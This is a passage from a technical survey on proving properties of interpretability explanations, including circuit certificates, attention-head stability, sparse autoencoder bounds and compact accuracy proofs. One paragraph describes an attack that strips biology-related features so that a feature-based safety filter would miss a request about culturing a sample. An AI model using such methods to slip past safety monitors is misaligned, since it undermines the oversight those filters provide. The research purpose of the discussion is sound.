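This test can be too easy when the box is small. If z equals x, patching changes nothing, so even an empty circuit reproduces the network. In the two-feature network with x = (0.80, 0.78) and a tolerance of 0.05, taking both units' values from z gives an output of max(z1, z2) − 0.5. This differs from the true 0.30 by at most ε, so the empty circuit passes up to a radius of 0.05. The circuit that keeps ReLU(x2) passes only up to 0.025, because its own unit no longer changes together with the patched one.

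On MNIST, verified circuits also grew with the radius, from an average of 11 neurons at 0.005 to 23 at 0.05. A circuit certified over a narrow range of patches may be small only because the patches were close to the original activations. To show that the other components are irrelevant, the range would have to include activations from clearly different inputs, such as images of other classes.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

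People generally find smaller circuits easier to understand, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a network of six components and two binary inputs, x1 and x2. The network outputs the exclusive or (XOR) of its components' outputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component v1 outputs x2, v2 and v3 both output x1, v4 and v5 both output x1 XOR x2, and v6 always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x2. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x2 for every input.

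| Notion | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component is such that removing it breaks the circuit | all six |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks the circuit | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | no smaller circuit inside it is faithful | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | v1 |

Removing either v2 or v3 alone breaks the circuit {v1, v2, v3}, but removing both does not, because v1 is enough by itself. The circuit {v2, v4} computes x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2), which equals x2, and neither v2 nor v4 computes this alone. The circuit {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} is locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output, although the paper presents it as satisfying only the weakest notion. The full set of six is a correct example of that case, because v6 can be removed without changing the output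 but v1 cannot.

Stronger minimality guarantees generally take more queries. For a network with 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 7 queries. Making repeated passes until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but may take over 2,600 queries. For input features, one pass is enough to find a minimal explanation because sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that fixing an extra feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Circuit faithfulness is not monotonic, since in the XOR network, adding v2 to the faithful circuit {v1} makes it unfaithful.

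Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass gives a subset-minimal circuit under three conditions. The check must cover inputs and patches together, the patches must come from a region that contains the inputs, and any activations that components can reach separately must also be able to occur together. The last condition is very demanding. In a plain layered network, earlier neurons determine a later neuron's value, so they can meet this condition together only if the later neuron is constant. Even neurons in the same layer can fail it. In the two-feature network, ReLU(x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2) can each reach 1, but no input makes both equal to 1.

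The paper's method for finding the smallest circuit also relies on monotonicity. It looks for small sets of components whose removal from the full network breaks the behaviour. If monotonicity holds, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each set, which gives a lower bound on circuit size. On MNIST, some circuits from the one-pass search matched this bound. Without monotonicity, the bound can be wrong. In the XOR network, removing any one of v1 to v5 from the full set changes the output, so the method would require all five in every circuit, although v1 alone is enough.

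Letting every patched component vary independently over an interval computed by bound propagation would restore monotonicity. A component that runs normally never leaves its interval, so adding it to a circuit could only narrow the set of possible outputs. If the verifier resolved every query, a single pass would give a subset-minimal circuit. The circuits would be larger, though, because the intervals include combinations of activations that no input produces.

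### Circuits that survive a change of examples

A proof that a circuit agrees with the network does not address whether other examples of the same behaviour would have led to another circuit. *Certified Circuits* addresses this by applying randomized smoothing to the example set, with random deletions in place of noise. The method works with any discovery algorithm that returns a list of components:

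1. Delete each example independently with probability p and run the discovery algorithm on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the result.
3. Certify a component as in the circuit if its share of appearances is above a threshold τ, and as out if its share of absences is above τ. Otherwise abstain, which leaves the component out of the reported circuit.

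The certified radius counts edits to the example set, where an edit adds, removes or swaps one example. Suppose two sets differ by r edits. A random deletion removes all the edited examples with probability pʳ, and when it does, the remaining examples are equally likely under both sets. The share of votes for a component can therefore differ by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ remains a majority if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which gives

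r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the fraction is 5.67 and the radius is 5. Five edits can lower a 95% share by at most 41 points, to 54%, while six could lower it to 48%. Raising p to 0.99 increases the radius to 59, but each run uses only 1% of the examples on average.

*Certified Circuits* states in its theorem that the decisions cannot change within this radius, but its proof shows only that the majority vote cannot change. The same gap exists in the pixel votes for attribution maps. The circuit can therefore change. A component with 96% of the votes could fall to 55% after five edits, and a second run would then abstain and drop it. A component that narrowly missed the threshold could also enter the circuit. The proof guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that every component certified as part of the circuit would win a majority vote on any example set within r edits.

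The large radii of 42 to 59 reported for two of the three GPT-2 tasks depend on how the program handles an empty example set. These tasks use 100 prompts with p = 0.99, so a run uses one prompt on average, and 37% of runs use none. A component can therefore get 85% to 95% of the votes only if the discovery algorithm also returns it for most of the empty sets. The radius of 9 on the third task, with p = 0.95, is more convincing because fewer than 1% of runs are empty.

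More examples solve this problem. On the image network ResNet-101, a radius of 59 gave poor circuits with 50 images per class but good ones with 1,000. The extra runs take little time because the program scores each image once and reuses the scores. Producing a certified circuit for ResNet-101 took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for an ordinary one.

### What the smoothed circuits achieve

*Certified Circuits* reports that its circuits are smaller and more accurate than the usual ones. The table compares them with circuits made of the top-scoring components, each at its most accurate size. The vision results use a radius of 1.

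| Network and data | Full network | Usual circuit | Size | Certified circuit | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 70% | 95% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 40% | 94% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small, choosing the right name | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, choosing a later year | 100% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 1% |

ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and the circuits for it were found using ordinary ImageNet pictures. In the name task, the model completes sentences ending in words such as "Rachel gave a drink to" with the name of the other person mentioned. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the accuracies of the certified and usual circuits were within about 2 percentage points of each other at their best sizes.

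The vision accuracies score each circuit only on images of the one class it belongs to, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% for crocodiles. This is how a circuit can reach 94% on photographs that the full network gets right 7% of the time. Such a circuit does not reproduce the network's behaviour on those photographs, which a faithful explanation should do. A fairer test would run the circuit on images of every class and count how often it agrees with the full network, including on the network's mistakes.

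The evidence that the method removes accidental features is better. For the class "digital watch", the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the neurons on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists. Repeating the procedure with 40 random seeds gave circuits that overlapped by 97% on average. On most datasets, circuits rediscovered on unusual photographs of the same classes also overlapped more than the usual circuits did.

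### An attention head that keeps its target

An attention head in a transformer lets each word draw on the other words in the text. For each word, it scores every word it may draw on and converts the scores to weights that add up to 1. Researchers often name a head after the word it attends to most. Earlier work on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small classified heads 0.1 and 0.10 (heads 1 and 10 of layer 0, the first layer) as duplicate-token heads because, at a repeated name, they attend to its earlier occurrence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies whether such a pattern persists when the input changes slightly.

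A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the perturbation set lets each number change by up to ε. In the proof for the top target, each number is its original value plus ε times a variable between −1 and 1. A score is the product of two quantities that depend linearly on these variables, so a rival word's lead over the current top word is a quadratic function of them. This lead is at most the constant term, plus the absolute values of the coefficients of the linear and cross terms, plus any positive coefficients of the squared terms.

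For example, if the lead is −1 + 0.3a + 0.2b² − 0.4ab, the limit is −1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the rival can never catch up. GPT-2 rescales the embeddings before computing the scores. This adds a non-quadratic part, and the proof adds the worst case for that part. Keeping the variables in the formula lets opposing effects cancel, which plain intervals cannot do. At ε = 0.001 in GPT-2's first layer, this method certified 70% of cases and interval bounds certified 52%, while attacks failed to change the target in 73%.

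Two other certificates cover how much weight a head gives to chosen words and how concentrated its weights are. They also use the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. If the ranges are treated separately, the second weight could reach 0.5 and tie with the first. But the first and third add up to at least 0.7, so the second is at most 0.3 and stays below the first.

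On 60 name-completion prompts, the two duplicate-token heads gave very different results at the second occurrence of the name.

| Head | Attends to the earlier name, unperturbed | Certified, ε = 0.0005 | Certified, ε = 0.001 | Certified, ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

Inspecting single inputs reveals part of this gap, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as invisible there. Even without a perturbation, head 0.1 attends to the earlier name in only 36 of the 60 prompts. The certificate also shows that the head's top target changes easily in nearly all of them, or at least that the method cannot rule out a change. These radii are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so none of these certificates covers replacing a word.

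The method also works with other perturbation sets, including the region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. On BERT-tiny, a very small language model, the two heads of the first layer passed every check on the small boxes but differed on the paraphrase region. That region is more relevant to whether a head does the same thing for every wording. But most of its points are mixtures of sentences, and the paraphrases must all have the same length.

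### Which of the attention bounds are proofs

The top-target certificates for the first layer, including the two heads in the table, come entirely from formulas. For deeper layers and the network's final output, Zhang and colleagues replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation. They bound its error by taking an estimate from 30 sampled points and multiplying it by a safety factor. The full-vocabulary result for GPT-2's next word uses a further estimate from 20 samples. The deeper results are therefore statistical estimates, although Zhang and colleagues call them sound.

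Some of these certificates were false. With a safety factor of 1.5, attacks changed the predicted word in two certified GPT-2 cases. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2.0, and then no attack contradicted a certificate in 450 combinations of input and radius on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. They kept the factor at 1.5 on a four-layer synthetic model, where the method certified 34 of 40 last-layer cases at ε = 0.005. Attacks failed in only 32 of the 40, so at least two certificates were wrong.

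A formula gives the error limit without samples, but on the synthetic model its values were 75 to 2,000 times as large as the sampled estimates, too loose to certify much. A formula tight enough to match the sampled estimates would turn the results for deeper layers into proofs. Even the sampled method misses many apparently stable cases. In GPT-2's second layer at ε = 0.001, it certified 48% of cases, while attacks failed in 78%.

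A head certified to always attend to the same word may also be unimportant to the output. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1,218 parameters on a task that requires noticing a repeated word, and compared two of its heads. At ε = 0.02, one head's attention was certified stable in 97% of cases, compared with 72% for the other. The more stable head turned out to contribute little, because the task needs attention that moves with the repeated word. Removing it left the model more accurate under attack than removing the head that a gradient criterion would have chosen (84.5% versus 78.5%, averaged over 20 training runs).

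### Building a circuit that a solver can check

Transformers are hard to verify partly because attention multiplies activations together. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changed the network to avoid this. He trained a network the size of GPT-2 small with a piecewise-linear substitute for softmax (the function that converts scores to weights) and a variant of ReLU in place of GPT-2's smooth activation function. He then removed the normalization steps. On a standard text dataset, the final model's loss was 3.21, compared with 3.13 for an ordinary GPT-2 trained the same way.

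The task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani replaced two attention heads with short symbolic programs that select an earlier word by its identity and position. He froze every other parameter and adjusted only how the programs' results feed into the rest of the network. The resulting circuit has three edges, from the embedding to the first feedforward layer, from there to one program head, and from that head to the output. He checked four properties over 1,280 listed prompts:

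- The circuit chooses the same mark as a reference program on every prompt.
- The choice depends only on the type of the opening mark, not on the other content.
- Deleting any one of the three edges changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- The choice stays the same when every activation just before the output moves by up to 0.01.

The four checks took 67 seconds in total. The first three compare listed cases, so exact arithmetic on each prompt is enough. The last covers infinitely many activations, but it has a simple formula. If m is the chosen mark's lead and u is the difference between the two marks' output weights, the choice holds up to a radius of m divided by the sum of the absolute values of u's entries. The smallest radius over the prompts was 0.015.

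The proof does not show that the original network worked this way. When Somani removed both heads from the model before inserting the programs, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because other parts of the network could do the same job. Those parts remain in the final model. He also reports a counterexample outside the listed prompts.

His failed searches are as informative as the final circuit. Before inserting any programs, he looked for circuits that matched the unmodified heads, selecting them on one set of prompts and testing them on fresh ones. A 17-edge circuit for quotation marks got 511 of 512 right. For choosing between square and curly closing brackets, an early circuit got 247 of 256 right, and the only exact one contained all 144 attention heads. So a small circuit can be nearly right on new prompts, but an exact one may need almost the whole network.

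### What each certificate leaves unproved

| Work | What the certificate covers | Largest network | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | every input or patch in a small box | 72 filters | that the circuit agrees with the network elsewhere, or that other examples would give the same circuit |
| *Certified Circuits* | every example set within r edits | GPT-2 small and ViT-B/16 | that the circuit agrees with the network on any input |
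| Zhang and colleagues | small changes to word embeddings | first layer of GPT-2 small | that the head affects the output, or keeps its target when a word changes |
| Somani | 1,280 listed prompts | modified network the size of GPT-2 small | that an unmodified network uses the circuit, or that it works on other prompts |

Combining methods could close some of these gaps. For example, one could select a circuit by voting over example sets, so that its components do not depend on a handful of examples, and then use the doubled network to prove that its output matches the full network's within a box. On the 72-filter CIFAR-10 network, this check would add only a few queries to the vote. If the check failed, the extra components needed to pass it would show what the vote had left out.

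The same combination cannot yet be applied to GPT-2. Using the doubled network would require bounds on the difference between two 12-layer transformers, and the rigorous bounds so far cover only attention in the first layer. Extending them to deeper layers depends on the error formula for those layers.

The names people give to components are also uncertified. "Duplicate-token head" describes what a head does, but the certificate covers only whether the head's top target stays the same. To certify the name, someone would have to write it as a program that predicts the head's attention, then prove that the head matches the program over a region of inputs. Somani's head satisfies its description because he built it from a program. No one has yet certified a trained head's name over a region of inputs instead of a list of prompts.

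## Checking replacement networks and whole-model explanations by proof

Some names in research on language models, such as "duplicate-token head", refer to parts of the model itself, but many of the best-known ones refer to parts of a replacement network. This is a sparser, more readable network trained to reproduce some of the model's activations or computations. Researchers use replacement networks because a single neuron in a language model tends to respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. In 2026 they began to prove limits on how much a replacement can differ from the model. Others have tried to turn an explanation of a whole model into a guarantee of the model's accuracy.

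### What a feature label describes

A language model such as GPT-2 represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block applies attention, then a small feedforward network (MLP) that transforms each word's list separately.

A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the list h at one point in the stack. It computes a much longer list of features, φ(Wh + b), where φ sets most entries to zero, and approximates h as a weighted sum of the few that remain. In GPT-2, h has 768 numbers, and a widely used autoencoder for it has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active for a given word. A transcoder has the same form but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input.

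Another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". The label is a claim about when the feature is active in the replacement network, and it applies to the original model only as far as the two networks agree.

A replacement network can closely match the original network's outputs and still misdescribe how the original computes them. Suppose someone builds a transcoder ReLU(x1) − 0.5 for the two-feature network from earlier sections, ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5, and labels its single feature "x1". The two networks give identical outputs as long as neither input moves more than 0.01 from (0.80, 0.78), so the label predicts the output correctly there. But neither unit of the original network computes x1, since one responds to x2 and the other to x1 − x2.

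Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite two more reasons for caution. Autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features, and automatic labels score about as well on models with random weights as on trained ones.

### How paraphrases change the features

Ladner and Althoff tested whether the same features stay most active when the wording changes. They took 1,000 sentences, chose a word with many meanings in each, and altered the text before it. The mildest change swaps one word for a synonym, the medium one swaps every content word, and the strongest has a language model rephrase the sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features at the chosen word before and after the change. The overlap score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so a score of 0.33 means that 10 of the 20 features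 stayed in the list. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Model | Autoencoder: mild | Medium | Strong | Transcoder: mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
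| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 | not tested | | |

Ladner and Althoff computed these scores from a box around each sentence's paraphrases, not from the paraphrases themselves. The box was the smallest one containing the activations of all the paraphrases, with one range per coordinate. An attack then searched it for the point with the lowest overlap. Nearly all points in such a box match no real sentence, so ordinary paraphrases may well disturb the features less than the scores suggest.

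The paper's opening example has the same weakness. A user asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. Four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" describe biology, and a safety filter based on features could use them to block the request. An attack removes all four. The permitted rewordings are slight, such as "somebody" for "someone", but the attack removes the features at a point in the region around the reworded sentences, so the example does not show that any actual sentence would get past the filter.

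A change in features can also be correct. In the GPT-2 experiments, the model itself changed its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) on 21% of the mildest paraphrases, and a faithful replacement should reflect that. A low overlap score can therefore come from a fragile model, a poor replacement or both. Repeating the test only on paraphrases that barely change the model's predictions would help separate these causes.

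### Bounding the gap between model and replacement

A high overlap score is not enough either. An autoencoder with the same features active for every input would score a perfect 1 while ignoring the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore certify the match between the two networks as well. They call a replacement δ-equivalent to the model on a region if, for every activation h in the region, no coordinate of the replacement's output is off by more than δ:

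- for an autoencoder, the largest entry of |h − SAE(h)| is at most δ;
- for a transcoder, the largest entry of |MLP(h) − TC(h)| is at most δ.

This condition also has a trivial solution, since a network that copies h exactly has δ = 0 but explains nothing. The condition is informative only when the replacement has few active features.

Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs directly, as Hadad and colleagues did for circuits. Bounding each output separately would be less precise. In the two-feature example, with inputs moving by up to 0.01, the network and its transcoder each produce values from 0.29 to 0.31. Subtracting these ranges allows a gap of up to 0.02, although the true gap is zero. The verifier instead encloses each network in a linear function of the input plus an error interval, then subtracts one linear function from the other. The parts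 they share cancel, leaving only the errors and the real disagreement.

The verifier avoids the slowdown that the large number of features would normally cause, because an autoencoder has only one nonlinear layer. Its linear part collapses into a single matrix of the model's own width, so the verifier never has to store a set with 24,576 dimensions. Ladner and Althoff checked these extra steps in the proof assistant Lean. To find the smallest provable δ, they start at 100 or more, halve δ after each success, double it after each failure, and then narrow the range. A typical search for one sentence and one layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop. An attack that looks for the largest actual difference gives a lower limit on δ.

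For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the certified gap was below 1, about as much as the paraphrases move the activations. Both the certified gap and the gaps that attacks found grew with depth, so loose bounds alone cannot explain the trend. Transcoders had larger gaps than autoencoders, which is unsurprising because they have to imitate a computation rather than copy their input.

The method also handled Llama 3.2 1B, whose autoencoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 32 strongest. At layer 1, the median certified gap was 0.23 for the mildest paraphrases and 1.9 for the strongest, while attacks found gaps of 0.06 and 0.19. The bounds are thus up to ten times as large as the gaps the attacks found. The rule that keeps only the strongest features partly explains the difference, because the verifier could not determine whether nearly any of the 131,072 features would stay active under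 the strongest paraphrases.

### Training the replacement to pass

Ladner and Althoff then continued training GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the volume of the set of possible errors, much as Wicker and colleagues penalized the range of the gradient. This cut the median certified gap by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, but reconstruction of unaltered sentences got slightly worse.

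Even after training, the median bound was between 48 and 60, depending on the weight of the penalty, and the bound exceeded 800 for a quarter of the test sentences. The boxes around the paraphrases at this layer had a median radius of 0.69, so the certified error is roughly 70 times as large as the change in activation that the features are supposed to describe. Since δ depends on the worst of 768 coordinates, a few badly reconstructed ones could account for much of this error. A bound for each coordinate would show whether they do.

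The benefit of training also depends on the size of the region. When each coordinate could move by at most 0.01, training raised the median bound from 11 to 30, but when the limit was 0.1, it lowered the bound from 320 to 95.

The new autoencoder also did not give a stable explanation. Of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box. An average of 14 features were active, so some of the other places must belong to inactive features. Ladner and Althoff attribute the result to the fragility of GPT-2 itself, which is plausible but untested. Retraining also changes what activates each feature, so the old labels need checking again. A replacement that matches the model closely may still lack a feature for some dangerous concept.

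Each of these certificates covers one layer. The region at layer 6 is a box around activations recorded there, and no proof shows that the activations stay inside it under every permitted change to the input. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying one block at a time. If the set of outputs proved for each block fits inside the box assumed for the next, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole model. For GPT-2's layer 6, the assumed box is about five times too small. Enlarging it would make the bounds much looser, because in their tests a fivefold increase in the radius, from 0.1 to 0.5, raised the trained autoencoder's median bound from 95 to about 18,000. Combining the proofs would therefore require tighter bounds or a more robust model.

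### A guarantee about average loss

A weaker guarantee is already available for larger models. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the later layers unchanged, and measure how much the model's loss increases. The loss is the average negative log probability, in bits, that the model assigns to the actual next token. Guessing uniformly from Llama-3-8B's vocabulary gives a loss of 17 bits.

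From a sample of text, they derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss that holds with high probability. The limit is the sum of the modified model's loss, the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction, a penalty for features that did not appear in an earlier calibration text, and margins for sampling error. They call the certificate non-vacuous if this total is below the loss from guessing. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the limit was 8.2 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that testing the model directly gives a much tighter limit of 5.6 bits, so the certificate is useful only as a test of the autoencoder.

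The test is lenient. If the reconstruction adds g bits to the loss, g enters the total twice, once in the modified model's loss and once as the change. Llama's own loss in these experiments was 5.3 bits, so an autoencoder could pass while adding as much as 5.8 bits. At layer 20, a conservative version of the certificate passed with 450,000 samples, although the modified model chose the same next token as the original only 36% of the time.

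At layers 4 to 16, no amount of data would bring the total below 17 bits. This may be partly because the evaluation keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, whatever rule the autoencoder was trained with. In GPT-2, the choice of layer mattered much less.

A guarantee can also concern something other than the model's own predictions. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves results about simple predictors newly fitted to the reconstruction. These results do not imply that the model's existing later layers can use the reconstruction.

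### Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

All these certificates compare a replacement with the model at one layer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation of a whole model by the accuracy bound it helps them prove. They write a program that computes a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights, and they prove that the bound holds for any weights. A wrong explanation can therefore make the bound low but not false.

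The full proof consists of that general argument plus a record of running the program on the model in question. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A program that always returns 0% finishes instantly, but its bound is useless. Brute force runs the model on every input and returns the exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding of the model and soon becomes too slow as the number of inputs grows. A good explanation makes the proof much shorter than brute force without lowering the bound much.

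Gross and colleagues tried this on the task of finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, which reached an average accuracy of 99.92%. Their explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the sequence 10, 38, 40, 12, the 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 38, or 92% of the total, and the other two get almost none. If the other three numbers are all 39, the 40 gets only 53%.

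Because the head outputs a weighted average, a mixture of distractors is no harder for the model than the worst of them alone. The proof therefore needs to check only simplified sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other. For 10, 38, 40, 12, these include 40, 38, 38, 12 and 40, 10, 10, 12. If the model gets all the simplified versions right, it gets the original right. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers, and the program computes their shared matrices only once.

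Shorter proofs don't loop over three numbers. They assume the worst about the last number separately from the largest, or treat all much smaller numbers as equally bad. The table gives averages over the 151 models. "Free parameters" are the values that the proof's assumptions leave open, which the program has to read off the model. For brute force, they are the 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

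| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Check simplified sequences | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also approximate the attention scores | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

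The explanation thus makes the proof about four million times shorter while lowering the bound by less than 5 percentage points. Shorter proofs generally left fewer free parameters. For proofs of similar length, the bound was higher in models whose attention scores came closer to simply favouring larger numbers. Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that bounds are tighter when the explanation fits the model better.

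The bound also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. Suppose the program needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every triple. Minimizing the two terms separately lets y take one value in f and another in g. The averaging step first moves the average of g over z into f, which keeps y consistent for most of g. This doubled the bound, from 34.9% to 70.2%, without adding computation or reducing the number of free parameters. It helps because some parts of the model barely vary with one of the inputs, so some of the gain comes from understanding the model. But a low bound may also mean that nobody has found the right inequality yet.

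Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs against criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because the method rewards accuracy and simplicity together and can be used to score an explanation from any source. They say that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

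### Why small errors grow

Proofs are hard to scale mainly because an explanation leaves out part of the network, and a proof has to assume that this part takes whatever value lowers the model's accuracy most. In the largest-number models, the matrix of attention scores is a product of several smaller matrices, and its main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. Approximating the product by that one pattern adds little error. Approximating each factor separately would be faster, and each separate error is small, but the worst way of combining them gives an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

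A hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1 because most of them cancel, but they would add up to 1 if they all had the same sign. To use the smaller figure, a proof would need a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, readable reason exists.

### Explaining networks with MLPs

The models that find the largest number have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to the MLP in a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier work had described this MLP's inputs and outputs, but had confirmed how it turns one into the other only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 neurons approximate integrals of trigonometric functions. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and the total area gives the correct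 answer the highest score.

A program can compute a bound on the error from the width of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, without running any inputs. For the four frequencies that the main model uses, the certified error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size, while the true error was between 3% and 5%, so the explanation is much more accurate than the proof can show. Errors from overlaps and gaps between the rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues had no fast way to account for this. Their bound also covers only this step of the computation, not the model's accuracy.

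Compact proofs can also help choose between explanations. Two research groups had given different accounts of networks that learn to combine permutations, such as reorderings of five objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both had missed and built an idealized network from it. The paper's program bounds the correct answer's lead in the idealized network and how far the real network can deviate from it. If the lead is larger than the deviation, the real network is right on that input.

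For five objects, this certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and ran three times as fast as brute force. The two earlier explanations gave no useful bound, which is evidence that they are incomplete, although a cleverer proof might still get one from them. The threefold speedup is small compared with the four-million-fold speedup in the largest-number task.

### Building the proof from a replacement network

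In all this work, someone had to study each model and write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how a replacement network could supply the explanation. A crosscoder is an autoencoder with a single list of features from which it reconstructs the activations of many layers at once. The proof follows the reconstruction error through the model:

error at layer l ≤ K × (error at layer l − 1) + new error at layer l,

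where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the limit after 12 layers is about 41. This is the compounding problem again, and the paper reports that its bounds for whole models are vacuous. Only within a single MLP layer are they informative.

The new error measures how much the features interact. If only one feature affected each neuron, the effects of the features would add up. The proof keeps the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied 30% of a neuron's input on average. Penalizing the rest during training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%.

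The researchers then deleted all but the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer. With a moderate penalty, the crosscoder kept 63% of its ability to stand in for that layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. A stronger penalty halved the quality of the full reconstruction. The interaction formula covers only MLPs. A proof for the whole model would also need equivalent formulas for attention and normalization, and much smaller errors.

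### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine rather than how they combine in the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks with random weights. Its method uses a particular network's weights to calculate the mean of each layer's activations, how they vary together and, for more precision, higher-order statistics. It derives each layer's statistics from those of the previous layer, without running any input. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the estimates were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was greatest for rare events, which a sample is likely to miss.

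Such an estimate is not a certificate, because the theorem bounds the average error over random choices of the weights, and an individual network can be an exception. Training also creates dependencies between weights that the theorem does not cover. To replace worst-case bounds in a compact proof, the method would need an error bound that holds for a trained network, including the parts that the network's explanation leaves out.

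## Choosing what may vary and how to score the change

A correct certificate can still be of little use if its perturbation set leaves out changes that occur in practice, or if its score doesn't measure the part of the explanation that people read. Whoever runs the verifier has to choose both, because neither can be derived from a theorem.

### Small changes to every feature

Most certificates for inputs cover a ball, meaning every input within a fixed distance of the original. Balls are easy to pass to a verifier, and they are a good way to represent an attacker who can add any small enough noise. But a ball doesn't reflect how the model treats the inputs inside it.

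Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to an image, and the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. An explanation should change when the decision changes, so comparing explanation maps across such copies partly measures how fragile the model is. Kiourti and colleagues therefore count an input as similar only if it is close to the original and the score of the predicted class is also close. They train a small generator for each image to produce such inputs, which takes 46 seconds to 3 minutes.

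They then ranked attribution methods by stability on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three image datasets. The new score ranked the methods in the same order on both networks, but the older sensitivity score did not. This shows that the new score depends less on the model's accuracy. However, the generator may produce only some of the similar inputs, and a close output does not guarantee a stable map. In the two-feature network, swapping the feature values 0.80 and 0.78 leaves the output at exactly 0.30 but reverses the gradient.

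### How far away the next word is

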